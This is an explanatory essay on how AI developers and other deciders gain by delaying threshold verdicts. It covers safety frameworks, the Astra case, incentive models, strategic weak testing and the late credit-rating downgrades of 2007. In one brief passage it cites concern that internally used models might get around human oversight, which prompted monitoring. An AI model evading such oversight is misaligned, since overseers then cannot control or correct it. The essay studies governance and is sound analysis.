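# When the body judging AI safety profits from delaying its verdict

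## How a late verdict can pay the party that gives it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Usually the developer's own staff run these tests and weigh the results, and its leaders decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. If they decide it is, the company will have to spend money and time, so it can gain by reaching that decision late, even if nobody says anything false.

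A threshold is a line set in advance that should trigger a consequence when crossed, such as a downgrade for a bond, a suspension for an athlete, or stronger safeguards for an AI model. The verdict is the official decision on whether a threshold has been crossed, and the decider is the person or body with authority to give it, even if someone else gathers the evidence. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said a model needs stronger safeguards. They publish these in a safety framework, a policy that states the thresholds, the tests and who decides.

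### Who decides

The first such framework dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that itself tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks published by then. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for withholding a model from release, and eight give conditions for halting its development.

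Most of the thresholds are in words rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person who judges how much help is significant usually works for the developer. The final decision belongs to the chief executive or someone they name at OpenAI, the chief scientist at Cohere, executive officers or their delegates at Microsoft, and senior leadership at Amazon. Anthropic's policy of the time, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, which is further from the development team than most.

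Outsiders mainly advise. OpenAI commits to bringing in third-party testers if it judges that a release warrants them and good ones are available. Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures, but not of the substance of its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the leading developers, found that their frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. When it is unclear who is responsible for a verdict, it is hard to hold anyone to a deadline for it.

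### What a "yes" costs

OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example of how much work a company may delay when it judges that a model could be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that it had. By then the company had spent several weeks delaying parts of the model's development and release while it built and tested safeguards. It planned to open Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers first, and it warned ordinary users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set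 stricter security rules, partly because of an earlier security incident.

The developer bears these costs immediately, and its competitors do not share them. A timely "yes" mostly benefits people outside the company, who will never know which attack or accident the safeguards prevented.

### The default while undecided

Whether a developer gains or loses by delaying a verdict depends on what the rules allow in the meantime, even when the model, the tests and the doubts are the same. If a company may use a model until its leaders judge it dangerous, each week of delay lets the company sell the model or use it for research without paying for safeguards. If the company may not use the model until its leaders judge it safe, it loses sales each week.

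Existing rules contain both defaults. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, developers who sign agree to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to halt development if its models passed a set score on a coding benchmark before its tests for dangerous abilities were ready. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, leans toward the other default. If one of its models scores below an outside model that evaluators have found is definitely under the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too.

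One company can also face both defaults at once, because public release tends to need a prior decision and internal use often does not. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A developer whose staff already use a powerful model for research loses little when the verdict is delayed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a stricter default, in which structured safety documentation would be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. It calls the fullest form of such documentation, a "safety case", an aspiration.

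Reversing the default leaves the conflict of interest in place but changes the error it encourages. A developer that must wait for its own clearance has no reason to delay, but it has a strong reason to clear itself too soon. Under the European rule, for example, the party that may "only proceed" after finding the risk acceptable also makes that finding.

Two devices soften the choice between defaults. A provisional measure is a restriction that applies while the question is still open. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes several from August 2026. Before reaching a verdict on Astra, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet tighter security rules and monitored every use of it as an agent. A deemed verdict is a rule that treats silence after a deadline as a decision. It counters delay more directly because doing nothing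 still produces a verdict, but its effect depends on which verdict the rule supplies.

### Five forms of delay

A verdict can be late at several points between the moment a model gains an ability and the moment anything changes because of it.

- Postponing the test. Microsoft's framework requires a first check of its models at least every six months, so a model that improves sharply in the first month could go five more before anyone looks.
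- Not reaching a conclusion. The results are in, and the leaders ask for another round of tests.
- Changing the yardstick. A model comes close to the threshold, and the developer rewrites the definition of the dangerous ability.
- Not announcing. The leaders conclude in March that a model has crossed a threshold, and the public learns of it from the launch documents in June.
- Not acting. The developer announces the crossing and leaves the model in general use while it builds the safeguards.

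Each of these can be innocent, and the frameworks allow for most of them. Meta's leadership team may ask for more testing before it approves a release. If a model appears to make a catastrophic attack possible but staff then find further obstacles to the attack, Meta updates its framework and repeats the assessment. It pauses development in the meantime, so it has much less to gain from a slow answer. Anthropic's policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim protections that were quicker to install, if they gave the same level of assurance as the full standard.

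The law has begun to set dates for announcing safety findings. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. For risks from internal use, they must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A developer could therefore go three months without reporting a dangerous ability in a model it uses only internally and still comply with the rule.

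A rule against one form of delay can lead a reluctant developer to use another. If a regulator fixes the date of the test, the developer can still delay the conclusion. If the regulator fixes the date of the conclusion, the developer can revise the definition before then.

### Telling honest waiting from self-serving delay

Delaying a verdict is sometimes right. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's staff worried that the test material might have been in its training data. They built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, which gave them better evidence for the verdict. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Deciding too hastily that a model is dangerous also does harm, because the safeguards that follow can obstruct people who use it to defend computer systems.

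These tests are more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them, though. METR notes that the gap can be large, because later fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed. OpenAI, in its own framework, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that waits for better evidence will therefore learn, more often than not, that the model is more capable than it looked. That is a reason to apply provisional measures during the wait, and a developer that wants only the evidence should have little objection to them.

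Outsiders can't tell honest delay from self-serving delay at the time, but records can separate them later. The most important records are the dates when the model was ready to test, each result arrived, the decider reached a conclusion, the public heard and the safeguards took effect. The gaps between those dates measure four of the five forms of delay. The fifth, a changed yardstick, shows up when the framework's version history is compared with the dates of the test results. A note written before the extra tests began, stating what they were meant to settle and by when, would also help. The records should cover models that passed as well, because a developer that orders a second round of tests after every alarming result but never after a reassuring one is not simply being careful.

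Some of this paperwork exists. OpenAI says it will document the reports that go to its internal Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Anthropic's policy called for the chief executive to share a decision to proceed and the underlying report with the board and the trust that helps govern the company. Most of these files are private, so an outsider could use them to measure delay only if somebody had the power to demand them.

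### What experts expect, and where to look for evidence

People who study AI policy take the conflict of interest seriously. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in the survey, which ran in autumn 2024. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds scored 1.54, second only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which scored 1.56. Participants also agreed, at 1.44, that companies may downplay risks, "intentionally or unintentionally", to stay below a threshold.

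The answers were less hostile to developers than those figures suggest. Participants opposed letting companies alone set thresholds (-1.43), but they mildly favoured having companies assess their own models (0.79) and more strongly favoured assessment by accredited third parties (1.28). Support for telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold was much lower among private-sector respondents (0.5) than among the rest (1.33).

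It is easy to agree that a conflict of interest *can* influence a process. The statement that scored 1.54 is also about where thresholds are set, not when somebody declares one crossed. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, and an opinion survey cannot show how often verdicts come late or by how much.

Older institutions can supply some of that evidence. The seller of a bond commonly pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. A stock exchange collects fees from the companies and traders it polices. It is often a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor. A sports federation sells events that its best-known athletes help to fill. In all three fields, the body that decides has something to lose from a "yes", and the default usually favours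 waiting, because the bond keeps its grade, the share keeps trading and the athlete keeps competing until somebody rules otherwise.

The comparison is imperfect, mainly because AI thresholds are new, still changing and hard to measure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in the same month it was assessing Astra. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that AI has no such history. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, listed several open questions, including how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. The experts in the Oxford survey agreed that weak evaluations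 (1.21) and the lack of agreed accounts of how harm would occur (1.06) make capability thresholds difficult to set.

An AI developer has more honest reasons to hesitate than a rating agency, which has a century of defaults to study. The developer also has a more direct stake in the verdict, because it is judging its own product rather than another firm's. Its lateness is also harder to prove. When a borrower defaults, anyone can check how recently the agency gave it a good rating, but a model can cross a capability threshold without causing any public event that would reveal a late verdict.

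## A model of why a biased decider waits too long

Simple arithmetic shows how late an honest decider's verdict can be. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a model has crossed its threshold. Let h be the expected harm per week if it has and nobody acts, so a 1% chance each week of a $10 billion loss makes h $100 million. Let b be the weekly loss from acting, through lost sales, slower research and safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users.

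Waiting another week causes society p × h of harm on average, and acting imposes a loss of b. Society should therefore act once p exceeds b/h. Suppose the decider bears all of b but only a fraction f of the harm, because most of it falls on strangers. The decider then weighs p × f × h against b, and acts only once p exceeds b/(f × h). Whenever f is below one, the decider demands more certainty than society should demand.

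### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting costs $10 million a week, the harm would be $100 million a week, and the decider bears the full cost of acting but only a fifth of the harm. Society should act once the probability of harm reaches 10%, but the decider waits until it reaches 50%.

How long that takes depends on how fast evidence comes in. Evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, and 50% has log-odds of zero. If testing adds 0.5 to the log-odds each week, p rises from 10% to about 15%, 23%, 33% and 45% over the first four weeks, and reaches 50% after about 4.4 weeks.

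Over those weeks the expected harm, calculated using the current probability at each moment, is about $118 million. Not acting saves $44 million, so the delay leaves society about $74 million worse off. The decider keeps the whole saving and bears about $24 million of the harm, so it comes out $20 million ahead.

As the decider's share of the harm falls, the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast.

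| Share of the harm the decider bears (f) | Decider acts once p exceeds | Delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 4.4 |
| 0.15 | 67% | 5.8 |
| 0.11 | 91% | 9.0 |
| 0.1 or less | never | no limit |

At f = 0.1, the decider's share of the harm is $10 million a week even when the danger is certain. That only equals the cost of acting, so no further test could change its decision.

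The model assumes that b is the same for the decider and for society, which is rarely quite true. Some of a company's lost sales go to its competitors, so acting costs the company more than it costs society, which widens the gap. But the company does not bear all the losses of customers who needed the AI model, which narrows the gap.

### What each remedy changes

Separating the decider's pay from the product lowers b, the decider's own cost of acting. If deciders earn little from sales, that cost might fall from $10 million a week to $4 million. They would then act at 20%, and the delay would shrink to 1.6 weeks. At $2 million their threshold would match society's, and below that they would act too early. The aim is therefore to reduce the decider's cost in the same proportion as its share of the harm, rather than to eliminate it. For an official on a fixed salary who loses nothing from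 either a shutdown or a disaster, b and f are both close to zero, and the model gives no prediction of what the official will do.

Liability can raise f. A law that made the company pay for half the harm would also bring the decider's line down to 20%. But without insurance, a company can't pay out more than it has. One worth $2 billion could cover at most a fifth of a $10 billion disaster, so a court couldn't raise its f above 0.2.

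A deadline backed by a deemed verdict changes neither b nor f, but it caps the wait. Suppose a verdict is due two weeks after p reaches 10%, by which time p is about 23%. If silence counts as "crossed", the safeguards start then, 2.4 weeks sooner than the decider would have chosen. If silence counts as "not crossed", the decider only has to say nothing, and the deadline may do harm by closing the question. Even under the first rule, the decider can announce "not crossed" on the last day and defend the answer, because at 23% the danger is still less likely than not. A deadline therefore needs a stated standard of proof (10% in this example), or the decider will use its own.

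Faster evidence also shortens the delay. If testing added 1.0 to the log-odds each week, the delay would halve to 2.2 weeks. But a company that runs its own tests controls how fast the evidence arrives, and if testing added only 0.25 a week, the delay would double to 8.8 weeks.

### When waiting is worth something

So far the decider has been able to start and stop acting at will, incurring b only in the weeks when it acts. People who resist quick verdicts often have in mind cases where that is false. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers for good, and after a false alarm the public may take the next warning less seriously.

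The model can allow for this. Suppose that acting also has an unrecoverable one-off cost of $50 million, that a decisive test result is due in a week, and that the harm would last long enough that everyone would act on a positive result. Acting now costs $60 million whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real and $150 million if it is, because society bears a week's harm and then the one-off cost. Society should now act before the result only if p exceeds 60/150, or 40%, up from 10% without the one-off cost. The biased decider, who counts only $20 million of the week's harm, waits unless p exceeds 60/70, or about 86%.

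The objection is right and the correction is large, but it has limits. If the decisive result is four weeks away, society's line falls from 40% to 20%, because harm accumulates in the meantime. Waiting for better evidence is therefore a good reason to delay when the evidence is close and likely to settle the matter, but a weak one when the tests have no end date. If a week's use of a dangerous model also did $100 million of permanent damage, for instance because thieves copied it, the line for the one-week wait would drop from 40% to 24%. A provisional measure that costs $10 million a week, with no one-off loss, brings it back to 10%.

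Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, start from a standard formula for it. An irreversible step costs I and yields θ × X, where X is a public quantity that drifts and fluctuates over time and θ is a fixed quality that outsiders can't see. For an AI model, X might be how widely people use it and θ how dangerous it is. Someone who knows θ and has no bias should act when θ × X reaches β/(β − 1) times I, where β is a number above one that depends on the discount rate and on how X moves. The multiplier is more than one, so even an unbiased person waits beyond the point where the yield equals the cost.

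With the values Grenadier and colleagues use in one illustration, the multiplier is about 1.9. A person whose own cost of acting is 25% higher waits until the yield is about 2.4 times I. In that illustration, honest caution accounts for more of the wait than bias does, so an outsider who measured only the total delay would blame the decider for too much of it.

### Advice from someone who would rather wait

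In the two-threshold model, the decider also has the evidence. Often, though, a board or a regulator has the authority and depends on the developer's staff for the facts. Grenadier and colleagues study this arrangement. In one of their examples, a chief executive must choose when to close a struggling plant. She relies on the plant's manager, who knows its prospects but would rather close it later, because the closure would force him to relocate. He can tell her "wait" or "act" at any time. She knows how biased he is, but she can neither commit to a rule in advance nor pay him according to what he says.

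They prove that, unless his bias is very large, the manager tells the truth, but late. He says "act" when his own preferred moment arrives. The executive realises at once that the right moment has passed, but she can't go back to it and waiting longer would make things worse, so she does as he says. Knowing this, he has no reason to mislead her.

The paper's appendix gives a simple numerical example. The right time to act is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 2, and the manager wants to act one eighth later than that. If the right time is 1.4, he speaks up at 1.525 and she acts immediately. If he has said nothing by 1.875, she acts anyway, because she would learn little more by waiting.

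This cut-off protects the executive, and it comes earlier the more biased the manager is. If his bias is large enough, she ignores him and acts on her own information. But the cut-off exists only if the lowest possible θ is above zero, meaning that acting is bound to be worthwhile eventually. If θ might be zero and the bias is not extreme, she never acts unprompted. Although she has all the formal authority, the plant closes exactly when the manager would have closed it. AI verdicts look more like this case, since a model may not have the dangerous ability at all. A board whose only source is the developer's staff could then have the final say for years without ever speeding up a verdict.

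Handing the decision to the manager is no better for the executive, and it is worse whenever the cut-off would have protected her. In an earlier version of the paper, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) concluded that a firm should never delegate decisions such as plant closures, but may gain by delegating product launches, where the subordinate is usually biased towards acting too soon. A verdict that restricts an AI model already in use resembles a plant closure.

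A second source of information does shorten the delay in this model. Grenadier and colleagues add a steady chance that the executive will learn the truth independently. She may then act at the right time without the manager's help. The manager also speaks up earlier, because he can expect his silence to delay her for less time. An outside tester or a whistleblower could likewise lead a developer to speak up earlier, even without ever finding anything.

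Grenadier and colleagues also let the executive pay the manager a bonus if he recommends acting and she then acts. Even the best such bonus never removes the conflict, because the executive has to fund it herself and at some point would rather accept a little delay than pay more.

### Choosing the tests

All of this assumes that the manager knows the answer from the start. AI developers often don't know what their models can do until they test them, and they choose the tests. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models that situation, and one of its main applications is a drug company facing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Neither side knows at first whether a drug already on sale is harmful, and public news about its risks keeps arriving. The company can run any test at any time, strong or weak, and must disclose whatever it finds, but it can't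 commit to future tests. The FDA can order a recall at any time. The company wants stronger evidence before a recall than the FDA does, because some of the harm from a bad drug falls on others.

When suspicion is low, the two sides' interests are close enough for a kind of cooperation. The company runs no informative test until its own preferred time for a recall, then runs one that reveals whether the drug is harmful. If it is, the company recalls it voluntarily. The FDA expects this, so it waits longer than it would if it had only public news. The FDA still gains, because the benefit of the information outweighs the harm from the delay.

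When suspicion is high, the FDA won't wait that long. The company then releases information a little at a time, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". Whenever the FDA is about to act, the company runs a test just strong enough to hold it back. To use the invented numbers from earlier, suppose the regulator acts when p is above 10% and public news has pushed p to 15%. The company runs a test that catches 37% of dangerous products and never raises a false alarm. About one time in 18, the test proves the danger. Otherwise it finds nothing, p falls back to 10%, and the regulator waits. The test is real and the company publishes the result, but over the whole run of such tests the regulator does no better than if the company had given it no information.

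This is the more worrying of the two papers for AI safety, because it shows that a developer who must disclose every result can still delay by choosing a weak test. Verifiable evidence can even give a strongly biased party more power to delay than words alone would, because a regulator can ignore a biased adviser's claims but can't sensibly ignore a genuine negative result.

Outside testing does not solve the problem by itself either. A company under heavy suspicion would like to persuade the regulator to wait by promising one thorough test later, but the regulator need not believe the promise. Hiring a contract laboratory can make it believable. Orlov and colleagues predict that outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones but significantly delayed. In their model, the company picks the date so that a suspicious regulator ends up no better off than if it had relied on public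 news. So it would matter whether an AI developer or someone else sets the date of an outside evaluation.

The value of such promises depends on the details of the model. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024), a later paper, proves that a party that chooses the experiments and never minds delay can get everything it wants without being able to commit in advance. If that setting is closer to the truth, banning developers from making long-term testing arrangements would not speed up verdicts. Orlov and colleagues describe their own evidence from actual recalls as anecdotal.

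The incentives change under the opposite default, when the developer wants the decision sooner. Under Grenadier and colleagues' assumptions, advice then becomes vaguer, because the executive can respond to an early "act" by waiting. The outcome is better when tests are verifiable. Orlov and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the company tests and discloses everything at once, because any remaining doubt gives the regulator a reason to wait. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) reaches a related result for a party that is harmed by delay and must raise the other side's belief above a threshold. Under fairly general conditions, that party keeps its evidence fully informative and persuades only by choosing when to stop gathering it. A regulator who reversed the default would need to worry less about weak tests and more about a developer that stops testing as soon as the results look good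 enough.

### Deciders with a record to protect

Giving the verdict to a public body with nothing to sell may not prevent delay. A bank regulator, for example, earns nothing from the banks it keeps open, yet it may still have a reason to close them late. *The Economics of Bank Regulation* (Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor, 1995) summarises one such reason, which Boot and Thakor modelled in 1993.

The model has two periods. A bank with fully insured deposits chooses how much risk to take, and the regulator can check that choice and ask for a safer one. Later the regulator sees how much capital the bank has left and chooses whether to close it. Closing the bank is best for society once its capital is so low that it would gamble on investments that lose money on average. The regulator cares about society's interest, but it also wants a reputation for being good at monitoring, and a closure suggests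 that it missed something earlier. Boot and Thakor prove that the regulator's closure policy is laxer than the one that would be best for society. Banks expect this, so they take more risk in the first period.

The result depends on outsiders being unsure how good the regulator is and judging it by what happens to the banks it supervises. Insured depositors also have little reason to watch the bank, so nobody else disciplines it when the regulator fails to. If outsiders could see directly how well the regulator had monitored, closing a bank would not hurt the regulator's reputation, and the motive for delay would disappear.

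In the two-threshold model, a public decider has its own b in place of the company's. It risks its reputation rather than sales, and the damage is greatest when its verdict contradicts an earlier one. An AI evaluator that cleared a model in March would find it awkward to declare in June that the model had been dangerous all along. An evaluator that had never assessed the model would not have that problem, which is an argument for having different people do the second assessment.

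Closing a failing bank late is sometimes right, and banking theorists disagree about how often. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a model by Acharya and Dreyfus in which sparing a failing bank is always wrong, and another by Fries, Mella-Barral and Perraudin in which it is sometimes right. The results differ because Acharya and Dreyfus minimise the cost to the government as guarantor of deposits, while Fries and colleagues allow for bankruptcy costs and the chance that owners will put in new money. A third model, by Mailath and Mester, adds the loans that a closed bank would have made. A regulator that counts only its own insurance costs will close banks at a different point from one that counts everybody's losses, even if neither has a reputation at stake.

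## Credit rating agencies and the late downgrades of 2007

A credit rating is a letter grade that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to C, and grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". US laws and regulations limit how much lower-rated debt banks, insurers and pension funds may hold, so a downgrade below BBB− can force them to sell.

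Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies gave little warning of the fall in bond prices that began in late 1929, investors lost interest, and the business stagnated for decades. In 1970 the agencies started charging the sellers of bonds instead. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), which draws on subpoenaed documents from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), reports that 99% of outstanding ratings come from issuer-pays agencies.

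After issuing a rating, an agency is supposed to keep checking it, which the industry calls surveillance. At Moody's and S&P, software flagged securities with worrying monthly figures, and an analyst investigated them. The old rating stayed in place until a committee voted to change it.

Enron, an energy trading company, kept its investment-grade rating until days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The downgrade came late, but Enron had hidden much of its debt, so the case can't show how much of the delay was the agencies' fault. The mortgage ratings of 2004 to 2008 are better evidence, because investigators obtained dated internal messages.

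### What the agencies earned their money from

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are risky. The rating agency's model calculates how large the lower tranches must be for the top one to earn that rating. Banks also bought lower tranches from many pools and repackaged them as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), whose top tranches were also rated AAA.

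The agencies' CDO models used the existing rating of each mortgage security as an input, not fresh data on the mortgages, so an outdated rating on an old security also inflated the ratings of new CDOs. A prompt downgrade would have disrupted business that the agencies had not yet been paid for.

S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and $30,000 to $750,000 to rate a CDO. It charged $5,000 to $50,000 for surveillance and earned nothing extra for a harsh finding. Its revenue from rating these products rose from about $64 million in 2002 to $265 million in 2006, and Moody's had similar growth. In 2007, S&P had about 175 analysts rating new mortgage securities and CDOs, and about 40 monitoring all the existing ones.

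In the two-threshold model, the cost of acting, b, was the business an agency stood to lose, and the agency's share of the harm, f, was small because investors bore the losses. Courts had also kept f small by dismissing investors' suits after the agencies argued that ratings were published opinions, which the First Amendment protects.

### Holding on to a lenient yardstick

S&P's delays began with its rating models. The Justice Department's *Annex 1*, a statement of facts that S&P acknowledged when it settled with the government in 2015, describes how S&P updated its model for CDOs. In 2004 the head of the CDO group set commercial goals for the update. It was to have little effect on ratings in one profitable class of deals and to raise ratings by two or three notches in another class where S&P wanted more business. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he believed they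 would reduce S&P's market share.

S&P planned to release the new version after July 11, 2005, and sent details to several banks. One replied that S&P's existing model gave certain weaker pools better grades than its rivals' models did, and that S&P would lose this advantage with the new version. On July 20 the group's new head reported that the release had been "toned down and slowed down". The Senate subcommittee found that S&P then took more than a year to implement the model.

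The evidence about LEVELS, S&P's model for mortgage pools, is more contested. The government's complaint alleged that S&P planned to release version 6.0 in early 2005 but never did, according to Financial Advisor's *McGraw-Hill Defense Seen as Diversion Against U.S. Fraud Claims*. Insurance Journal (2013) quotes a March 2005 message in which S&P analyst Frank Parisi wrote that version 6.0 could have come out months earlier if S&P had not needed to "massage" its subprime and Alt-A figures to protect its market share. (Subprime loans go to borrowers with weak credit, and Alt-A loans require little proof of income.) Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the Senate subcommittee that management would not pay for a better model. S&P already rated about 92% of the market, so a better model would not have increased revenue.

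S&P had some honest reasons for caution. It told the subcommittee that it had bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002, and that the resulting equation predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P found that implausible and left the equation out of the model. LEVELS does not appear in the statement of facts, so S&P never acknowledged that part of the case.

This is a variant of changing the yardstick. S&P's analysts thought the existing measure was too lenient, and their managers delayed by leaving it in place. The managers didn't have to rewrite a definition, so outsiders comparing published versions would have seen nothing suspicious.

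### Not testing the old ratings

In July 2006 S&P tightened its mortgage model, so that new subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses to earn an investment grade. Moody's had raised its requirement by about 30% since 2003. But neither agency ran its revised model on the securities it had already rated, many of which contained the same kinds of loans. The Senate subcommittee concluded that this delayed thousands of downgrades.

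Both agencies told the subcommittee that a pool's payment record predicted losses better than a model. That is reasonable for a ten-year-old pool, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and the borrowers had never faced falling house prices or the higher interest rates written into their contracts. An S&P manager gave different reasons in an internal message of October 2005: too few staff, no suitable models for some assets, and worry about disrupting the market. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed to the subcommittee that the real reasons were a shortage of resources and fear of disruption.

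The agencies also postponed testing their existing ratings by keeping their surveillance teams small. Ernestine Warner, who ran S&P's surveillance of mortgage securities, complained in writing for two years. In December 2006 she reported that nearly 1,000 deals had performance data more than a month out of date. Almost half of her staff also helped to rate new deals, which took up to a quarter of their time. At Moody's, about 26 people monitored more than 13,000 CDO securities. Someone commenting on a draft publication suggested leaving out the number of staff, in case critics compared it with the number of securities.

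Warner told the subcommittee in an interview that her resources had been adequate, which is hard to reconcile with her messages. Moody's chief executive testified that the market had grown faster than the company could hire. That may explain part of the shortage, but in April 2007 S&P estimated with a staffing model that Warner's group was only seven people short. Even at $400,000 each, roughly what a managing director at Moody's earned before stock options, seven more employees would have cost $2.8 million a year. S&P's structured finance group, which rated these products, had revenue of $561 million in 2007.

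### Eight months of warnings

From late 2006, S&P staff were reporting that many ratings were wrong. The dates below come from the statement of facts and lead up to July 10, 2007, when S&P announced its first mass rating action.

| Date | What happened inside S&P | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2006 | Warner sends executives a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equal at least a quarter of the lowest rated tranche's cushion. | 238 |
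| January 11, 2007 | Minutes of a surveillance meeting record that tranches rated A and below are in trouble in 80% of deals. | 180 |
| February 7, 2007 | Surveillance staff recommend public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals. | 153 |
| June 11, 2007 | Staff report re-running all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. On average, tranches rated BBB or lower have more seriously overdue loans than cushion. | 29 |
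| June 29, 2007 | Managers bring forward tougher criteria, expecting large-scale downgrades. | 11 |

The February meeting is the clearest case of not reaching a conclusion. Staff wanted to put the lower tranches of about 30 deals on CreditWatch Negative, S&P's public notice that it might soon cut a rating, and the lower tranches of about 20 more on a private watch list. The agenda proposed further action once managers had "discussed and understood" the effect on the structured finance business.

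Five days later, a committee that included people from the group rating new deals approved warnings on only 18 tranches, from 11 deals. Warner wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said Warner regularly complained that executives were stopping her from making downgrades because they feared losing business. The manager in charge of surveillance said a colleague told him at the time that the head of structured finance, who worked outside the analytical side of the company, had decided to allow only "incremental downgrades".

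S&P can withdraw a CreditWatch warning if the loans recover. An agency that was unsure in February could therefore have issued the warnings without committing itself to any downgrade.

S&P's working rules also made it hard for analysts to reach a firm conclusion. A senior executive wrote in July 2007 that the surveillance team could downgrade a security only after the security had suffered actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time. Borrowers have usually missed payments for months before a mortgage pool loses money. The rule therefore required near certainty before a downgrade, whatever the analysts expected.

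Peter D'Erchia, who ran surveillance for all of S&P's structured products, told the subcommittee that he urged more downgrades in late 2006 and that the head of structured finance disagreed. He then received a poor evaluation, which he blamed on that dispute, and he lost the post in 2008 when S&P cut staff. S&P also moved Warner to a job without managerial duties. The subcommittee did not establish that S&P was punishing either of them, but other analysts could easily have concluded that it was.

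### The mass downgrades

On July 10, 2007, S&P put 612 tranches of subprime mortgage securities, with an original value of $7.35 billion, on CreditWatch. Moody's acted on 399 securities, worth $5.2 billion, the same day. Two days later, S&P downgraded 498 of the 612 tranches. By the end of July, it had downgraded more than 1,000 mortgage securities and almost 100 CDO securities, according to the Senate subcommittee.

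S&P decided on June 29 to speed up the change that would cause these downgrades, but did not announce the decision for 11 days. In the first week of July it issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. Moody's also issued nearly twice its usual weekly number just before it acted. The subcommittee suspected that the agencies were hurrying to collect fees, but did not prove it. Some banks had advance notice. A UBS banker wrote on July 5 that Moody's was meeting several of them to discuss when to start downgrading and how much damage the downgrades would do.

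S&P was also slow to act on what it knew. From February 7 to July 10, it kept rating CDOs made largely of subprime securities without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. One of these CDOs was Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. The bank selling it would not cooperate with S&P's analysts, and an S&P director wrote that such deals were unlikely to perform. When a tranche narrowly failed the model, the analysts kept working until they found an error that, once corrected, let it pass. On April 10, S&P gave three of its tranches AAA grades. The CDO was liquidated the following year.

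The downgrades continued for months. Moody's downgraded almost 1,500 CDO securities in the last three months of 2007. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch 6,389 subprime mortgage ratings and 1,953 CDO ratings, 357 days after S&P's surveillance staff asked for warnings on about 30 deals. By 2010, 93% of the subprime securities issued in 2006 with AAA grades had fallen below investment grade.

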